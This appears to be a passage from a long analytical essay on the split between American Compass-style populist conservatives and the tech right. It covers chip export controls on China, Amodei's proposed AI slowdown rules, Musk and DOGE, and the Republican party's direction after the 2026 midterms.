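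American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, sent senators a joint letter of support on September 9, signed by Cass and Brad Carson. They argued that chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips for Americans, so each sale there can delay an American buyer. In late 2024 Nvidia's new Blackwell chips were booked up for about 12 months, and in August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "everything's sold out".

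Nvidia said there was no real shortage. Cass and Carson replied that if Nvidia has plenty of chips, it can fill every American order and then export the rest, so the act should cause it no difficulty.

But the act could still cause delay. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that license reviews and paperwork would slow deliveries to American and foreign customers alike. He quotes Sacks's remark that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei", China's leading AI chipmaker. Howell also calls the act protectionism, because it would ration chips that the government already considered safe to sell. (American Compass, which supports tariffs, may not take that as an insult.)

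The letter has the better evidence on whether chips were scarce. Howell cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Huang had a reason to make demand sound strong, but the long wait for Blackwell chips suggests he was right. The act would have left American AI companies with more chips, so American Compass was not trying to slow AI down here.

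Sacks led the campaign against the act. By November the White House's legislative office had joined him and officials were calling lawmakers, including Scalise, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Nvidia opposed the act, while its customers Amazon and Microsoft welcomed changes to it. Khawam (2026) reports in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Congress dropped the act from the final bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

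### Should China run on American chips?

Sacks thinks Chinese AI should run on American chips. He argues that if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to buy from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, leaving those two with less money to catch up. In his view, American firms get the revenue, and the United States keeps some leverage over China.

He would also count it as a failure if, in five years, developing countries were running on Huawei hardware and DeepSeek models. But the GAIN AI Act would have left American firms free to compete in most of those countries, so this part of his argument does little to justify sales to China itself.

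American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, published in late 2025, calls for a ban on selling China advanced AI chips or the advanced machines that make them. It would also forbid Chinese companies to use controlled chips remotely. Its other proposals are more money for enforcement, technology that verifies where chips are, and a secure way to report smuggling.

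The paper's main argument is historical. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, American executives and the Clinton White House expected American companies to help shape its technology industry. American Compass argues that China instead acquired foreign technology, learned to make its own, subsidized its producers until they dominated, and then used that dominance as a weapon. By 2021, China had more than 80% of the world market for solar panels, which Americans had largely pioneered.

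Defenders of chip sales reply that Chinese customers might stay with Nvidia even after Huawei improves, because AI chips depend on specialized software and models built for one company's software are hard to move to another's. American Compass answers that large American companies are already designing their own chips for commercial reasons, to avoid depending on one supplier, and it sees no reason why the Chinese Communist Party could not do the same for strategic reasons. Chips bought now would therefore serve as "a bridge" until China's own are ready.

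Its production figures show how much China would gain from one. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies produced the equivalent of 3.67 million Nvidia B300s. Each B300 is roughly five times as powerful as Huawei's better chip, the 910C, so American output equaled about 18 million 910Cs, more than 20 times Huawei's output.

In *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, Cass credits the export controls with much of America's lead. Since October 2022, the American share of the world's AI computing power has risen from 51% to 74%, while China's has fallen from 33% to 14%. The controls probably contributed, but American companies also spent heavily on data centers in those years and would have gained share anyway.

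The disagreement is over whether selling chips to China slows Huawei enough to make up for the computing power China gains in the meantime. Beijing's behavior suggests it does not. The Chinese government told companies not to buy the H20, paused their orders for a stronger chip, and later reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips alongside American ones, according to Khawam. If Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei, it doesn't need an American ban to do so. But limiting purchases also means China gains less computing power than American Compass fears. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusals are a negotiating tactic, in which case China could still buy many chips.

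### From the H200 to the 2026 defense bill

In December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, to China, with a 25% tariff for the Treasury. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Exports of each chip to China can reach 50% of its American sales, or nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents. That is roughly twice the computing power that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

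Cass testified against the sales before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14. He opened by reading a passage from the administration's own AI Action Plan describing the denial of advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security. He said industry's arguments contradicted one another, because executives sometimes claimed that American technology could dominate China permanently and sometimes that China was catching up so fast that they might as well profit while they could. These claims conflict, but Sacks's argument depends only on the weaker claim that sales would delay China's own chips.

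Cass urged Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which treats chips much like weapons. The January 21 version would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and other adversaries. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing exports of chips like the H200, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale.

The second power may be weaker than it sounds, because a president can veto the resolution and Congress would then normally need two-thirds of both chambers to override. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms sales law on which the bill is modeled, and none has stopped a sale. But notification would bring sales into the open, and Cass had complained partly that officials were making these decisions "behind closed doors".

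American Compass praised the bill as "how America First policy looks". When someone on social media described it as an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." Within two days, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in strikingly similar words, and two of them made the same typo. Nobody has established who, if anyone, paid for the posts. One of the influencers, Laura Loomer, had attacked Krishnan's appointment a year earlier but was now on the same side as Sacks.

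The committee passed the bill anyway. In July Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act, got it into the Senate's version of the next defense bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). On August 27, 2026, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House leaders to keep it in the final version, along with two related bills (Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026)). Griswold signed for American Compass.

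| Bill | Main effect | House committee vote, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | bans sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries and adds conditions for others | 42–2 |
| Chip Security Act | requires technology that verifies where advanced chips are | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | brings American and allied controls on chipmaking machines into line | 36–8 |

The MATCH Act addresses a gap that American Compass had described in its paper, which is that American toolmakers face tighter export limits than their foreign competitors. In 2024, China bought 70% of the deep ultraviolet machines sold by ASML, a Dutch company. China is trying to make advanced chips with these machines, although they are not ASML's most advanced.

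The signers also cited reports that the Chinese developers of the Kimi K3 model had trained it on banned Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. They took this as a reason to enforce the controls better. The reports also suggest that after nearly four years of controls, Chinese chips were still not good enough to replace Nvidia's, which weakens the claim that restrictions quickly produce a Chinese alternative.

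The White House and the technology industry opposed all three bills, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). Some conservatives outside the industry also opposed them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for leaving chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming American chipmakers.

This time the restrictions got further. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators had needed his approval last to add the three bills to the defense bill, and the package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress still had to pass the final bill,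 and Trump had to sign it. Even then, American Compass would not get the complete ban it wants, because sales of the H200 could continue case by case.

### The tech right and a slowdown

AI developers and chipmakers have different interests in China. Nvidia earns money there, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who could use Nvidia's chips. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

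Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown in AI development also exposed a division within the tech right. Musk backed him, as did Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Musk's position is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that any deceleration will cost lives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

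Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks, no longer AI czar but still an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Musk had endorsed the September call, but that doesn't commit him to every part of the November plan, so he and Sacks may disagree less about the details than about the principle.

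Sacks's charge is plausible for the testing requirements, which a large company could afford more easily than a new competitor. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would apply first to the company with the strongest model, quite possibly Anthropic.

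## Who speaks for the right on technology

Cass set out his terms for an alliance with the tech right in an August 2024 essay for American Compass, before most of these disputes began. He wrote that every political movement, even a populist one, needs donors and the support of some elite. Wall Street had provided both for a generation of conservatives, and he blamed it for steering them into market fundamentalism. Now its influence was fading, and a group of Silicon Valley investors and founders, the "tech bros", was taking its place. He thought they "obviously belong on the Right side of the aisle", but warned that the coalition would be no stronger if it swapped Wall Street's doctrine for "West Coast techno-libertarianism".

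Cass worried about votes as well as doctrine. In his view, a politician who spends time promoting cryptocurrency is not talking about anything most voters care about, and people who are good at building companies may be bad at politics. He praised Andreessen's "It's Time to Build", an essay from the start of the pandemic, as politics done well because he thought it drew on real expertise and had broad appeal, but he did not mention Andreessen's later manifesto.

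Cass used Musk as his example of how to do it badly, calling him "a loose cannon and a political liability". In a conversation on X that month, Trump had joked with Musk about firing workers who went on strike.

### Musk and government efficiency

In September 2024 Trump proposed a commission on government efficiency, with Musk in charge. Griswold objected in American Compass' *Elon Musk’s definition of “efficiency” hurts American industry and workers*. He agreed that the government wastes money, citing $236 billion in fraud and improper payments in fiscal year 2023. But the Government Accountability Office, which produced that figure, has made more than 2,000 recommendations since 2011 for reducing overlap and duplication, so he suspected that a new panel would repeat its work.

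More fundamentally, Griswold objected that efficiency describes how well someone pursues a goal, not whether the goal is good. He thought Musk treated workers whose well-being costs too much as "a problem to be solved with layoffs". Musk refused to negotiate with Tesla's workers in Sweden, even though employers and workers there make their own agreements with little government involvement. Griswold thought conservatives should like that system. He also accused Musk of moving most of Tesla's production to Shanghai and letting China learn what it wanted from the company.

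These examples of how Musk runs a car company are a reason to worry about putting him in charge of civil servants, but Griswold wrote before the election and could not judge what Musk would do in government.

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office. The idea had admirers outside Silicon Valley because it combined conservative complaints about an overgrown bureaucracy with the technology industry's complaints about red tape. In an interview for a magazine article about DOGE, Cass questioned the simple choice between small and big government. That fits Griswold's point that a government's purpose matters more than its size.

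Musk left the administration at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump within days over the One Big Beautiful Bill. He objected to the bill's cost and had not come to support worker power, so American Compass could hardly claim the break as a victory. The tech right also kept its place in the White House, where Sacks still ran AI policy.

### Attempts at a truce

Vice President Vance has friends in both camps and once worked in the technology industry. On March 18, 2025, he spoke at the American Dynamism Summit, which Andreessen Horowitz organizes. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* describes the speech as an attempt to mend relations between Musk's faction and Bannon's. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said globalization had failed both.

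Vance blamed two mistakes. The first was assuming that rich countries could keep designing products while poorer countries made them. Firms that design products work closely with the firms that make them, sharing methods and sometimes employees, so the manufacturing countries became good at design too. The second was relying on cheap labor, which he called "a crutch that inhibits innovation". A company that can cut costs by hiring cheaply, whether abroad or through immigration, has less reason to invent anything. On this view, populists who want higher wages and founders who want to sell new machines both have reason to oppose cheap labor.

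Cass makes much the same argument about scarce labor and automation. Vance's evidence for it was thin. He said that productivity had stagnated in countries that imported a lot of cheap labor, such as Canada and Britain, and that the connection was "very direct". But productivity growth has also been weak in Japan, which admitted far fewer immigrants.

The argument also does not address the hardest case, skilled immigration. Founders who want to hire a foreign chip designer say they are looking for rare talent, not cheap labor. Vance's example of the administration's immigration policy was its crackdown at the southern border, not the H-1B visas that had divided his allies three months earlier.

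Vance did press the investors on the purpose of work. At a Silicon Valley dinner in about 2016 or 2017, he had said he worried that people who lost their jobs would lose something dignified even if someone replaced their income. The head of a technology company told him that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would give them a new sense of purpose. Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave. But he also told the summit that AI would mostly make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers. He praised a manifesto by Andreessen about building things in America, which sounds like the essay Cass had liked.

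The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith* that when a politician repeatedly denies that a tension matters, this is "excellent evidence that the tension is urgent and worrying". He did not predict that the coalition would collapse, because earlier conservative coalitions had held together for decades despite similar tensions.

A month before Vance's speech, Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had proposed an alliance between technologists and people who want to strengthen the family. She said technology could let more parents work from home, make education cheaper and give every child a patient AI tutor. She thought both groups had reason to fear an overbearing state.

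Conservative intellectuals had just published their own program, announced in the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025). They too wanted to use technology to renew home life, but they also wanted to protect children from its harms. Boyle was less forthcoming about those harms. According to The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, when someone asked her whether technology had been bad for families, she answered that critics should worry less about digital products and more about biotechnology, which she said Silicon Valley does not drive.

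A City Journal essay from autumn 2025 proposes a truce on more equal terms. It compares the two camps to the libertarians and traditionalists whom the writer Frank Meyer tried to unite in the early 1960s. Those groups had never agreed on theory, but both opposed communism and the left. Under the truce, the populists would "bring the votes", while the technologists would bring economic growth and capable leaders. Technologists would accept reasonable legal limits, and populists would stop treating the industry as an enemy. The essay is friendly to technology but concedes that the moratorium on state AI laws went too far, because its supporters had no plan for federal rules.

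A common enemy may keep two factions voting for the same candidates, but it is less help once they are in office and have to decide what the government should do about AI. At about the same time, Brad Littlejohn, then on American Compass's staff, wrote in WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* that the rift between the tech right and social conservatives had become "a gaping chasm".

John Ehrett declared the alliance over in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2026. He argues that it was bound to fail because the two sides disagree about what a human being is. Conservatives think people have fixed limits: they live in one body, belong to one family and place, and need work that gives them dignity. AI enthusiasts see such limits as problems to overcome. Conservatives could ignore this disagreement during the excitement over virtual reality and blockchains,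 which didn't change society very much, but AI made it impossible to ignore.

Ehrett's best evidence is a conversation with a prominent investor who had told a meeting that AI would lead to a flood of new small businesses. Ehrett chased him down the hallway to ask what kind of businesses, and after a pause the investor said AI replacements for call centers. Ehrett thought of a single mother with a call-center job, who needs work now and cannot wait for a basic income that may arrive around 2040.

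One investor's bad answer doesn't prove that nobody has a better one. Some of Ehrett's other complaints, such as wider access to abortion pills, have little to do with Andreessen or Sacks. He also speaks for social conservatives, whose concerns partly overlap with American Compass's. Griswold shares his view of work, but Cass wants more automation in factories and does not see human nature as an obstacle to it.

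American Compass has worked with supporters of technology. With the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress and an industrial group, it published a *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, which proposed federal investment in strategic industries. Free-marketeers objected, and The Daily Economy's *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook Isn’t Conservative* called the proposal central planning.

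### Voters, money and office

*How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro 2026) divides conservatives into three camps on AI. The skeptics tend to be religious or populist, and fear for jobs, families and local communities. They include Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists want to build quickly, and the moderates might join either side. Views on selling chips to China don't follow these divisions, because some research institutes that are otherwise friendly to AI oppose the sales.

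American Compass is hard to place in this dispute because it shares the skeptics' concern for workers but wants employers to automate more and the United States to lead in AI.

Polls favor the skeptics. Nicastro reports that most Americans think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, that its risks outweigh its benefits and that the government should regulate it. Republicans' views are similar. Some surveys find conservatives slightly more favorable to AI than liberals, while others find almost no gap between the parties. That makes it hard for Andreessen or Sacks to claim to speak for Republican voters.

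American Compass does not necessarily speak for the skeptics. Someone who wants to limit children's access to chatbots may have no opinion about works councils. Nicastro thinks the skeptics' great weakness is that they have no clear program of their own, especially on labor, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable. American Compass has a program, but it relies on labor policy, which Republicans prefer to avoid.

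The tech right has far more money than American Compass. Musk spent about $300 million to help elect Trump, according to Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. That is about 150 times the think tank's annual budget, which was just over $2 million in June 2025, when it had about ten employees, according to The Hill's *This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*.

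Money has not always decided the outcome. City Journal reports that Bannon and Mike Davis, an activist lawyer, were instrumental in the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium, although neither could match the industry's resources. The industry's opponents have also begun to raise money. The Institute for Family Studies' *big tech in the crosshairs of new coalition with lots to spend* (2026) reported that a new coalition planned to spend at least eight figures that year on protecting children from AI.

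American Compass's funding has attracted criticism. David McIntosh, the president of the free-market campaign group Club for Growth, told The Hill that Cass and his "far-left benefactors" had failed to raise the top tax rate. He named no benefactors in that statement. Funders on the left might well support a think tank that argues for unions and higher taxes on the rich, and readers may want to know who they are. But Cass would need to answer the same objections to these policies whoever paid for the research.

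McIntosh was right about the result, since the final tax bill contained no such increase. Cass was still encouraged that Republicans had considered one. He recalled that in a 2011 primary debate, every candidate had refused even a deal with $10 of spending cuts for each $1 of new taxes.

American Compass has a lot of influence for its budget because it invests in people who work on policy. More than 250 policy professionals belong to its membership group, and Cass said dozens of them worked in the Trump administration. Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, both spoke at its fifth-anniversary gala in June 2025. The tech right may have had fewer people in the government, but they were better placed to shape AI policy. Sacks and Krishnan worked on it directly, and Sacks secured the executive order against state AI laws and the sale of stronger chips to China.

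Nicastro wrote in August 2026 that the techno-optimists still held the "commanding heights" of the administration. But some of the people he interviewed thought Sacks's departure as AI czar had left a vacuum, and Trump's views did not seem fixed. Other conservatives were trying to change his mind. The American Conservative describes a backlash against the administration's AI policy that included an appeal from more than 60 of Trump's allies.

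The chip restrictions would be American Compass's clearest victory over Sacks if Trump signs them. But a Republican can vote for them out of concern about China without sharing any of Cass's views on markets or unions.

### The party after Trump

Cass treats Trump's victory in 2024 as a defeat for what he calls the Old Right and its "free trade, open borders, and anti-worker agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Right rides again*. The tech right could instead give much of the credit to Musk's money. A presidential election is poor evidence for either account, because people vote for a candidate for many reasons. A year later, the Washington Examiner's *National conservatism isn’t the future of the GOP* argued that candidates from Trump's movement tend to lose when he is not on the ballot.

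In November 2026 Republicans lost both houses of Congress. In *What's the point of the Republican Party?*, Stephens (2026) quotes Bannon as saying the party was having a "civil war". Stephens sees a choice between a politics of resentment and a politics of aspiration, and puts tariffs under resentment. Cass would presumably object, since he wants tariffs partly to get employers to invest in American workers and machines.

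Cass wrote about the party's future in the New York Times on November 11, describing a contest between the New Right and the "Reaganites", who believe that free markets help everyone prosper. *If Only the “New Right” Actually Existed* (Longman, 2026) quotes much of his case. Cass argues that markets spread prosperity only when companies can profit by doing something useful, so the government has to discourage offshoring, financial speculation and addictive apps. He also argues that workers get raises when they have the power to demand them. He wants stronger unions and smaller deficits, even if that means higher taxes, and he regards Trumpism as "transitional".

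The tech right is not a separate camp in this two-sided contest. Cass accuses the Reaganites of promoting cryptocurrency and resisting limits on addictive features in social media. He had complained about the tech bros' enthusiasm for cryptocurrency in 2024, so he seems to group at least some of the tech right with the old free-market conservatives. That grouping is an awkward fit for a tech-right figure like Musk, who backed a slowdown in AI, and for the technology-friendly groups that worked with American Compass on industrial policy.

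Ponnuru (2026), the editor of National Review, replied two days later in *False Choices for the Right*. He had some sympathy for both camps but did not think they "actually exist" as described. In a line that Longman quotes, he asked whether anyone could claim "with a straight face" that Republicans under Trump had become more fiscally responsible or more intent on fighting vice.

This is a strong objection to any claim that the New Right already runs the party. It is weaker against Cass's claim that Trumpism is a transition to something else, because the transition may be unfinished. But Cass still needs to show that Republicans are moving toward smaller deficits and stronger unions, and the tax bill suggests they are not.

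Longman likes much of Cass's program and would welcome a Republican faction that Democrats could work with, but he doesn't see elected Republicans who would pursue that program. There are some on technology, including Hawley on AI and Banks on chips, but they are much harder to find on unions and taxes.

*Republicans Must Move Beyond Trump and Rebuild the GOP After Midterm Defeat* (2026), from Ponnuru's magazine, National Review, called for a different change of direction, with new leaders and an agenda built around affordability, fiscal responsibility and effective government.

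Longman hopes a candidate will take up American Compass's ideas in the 2028 presidential primaries. Trump has said either Vance or Rubio could lead his movement after him, and both have courted American Compass. Vance is also close to Andreessen, so his nomination might not show which side had won.
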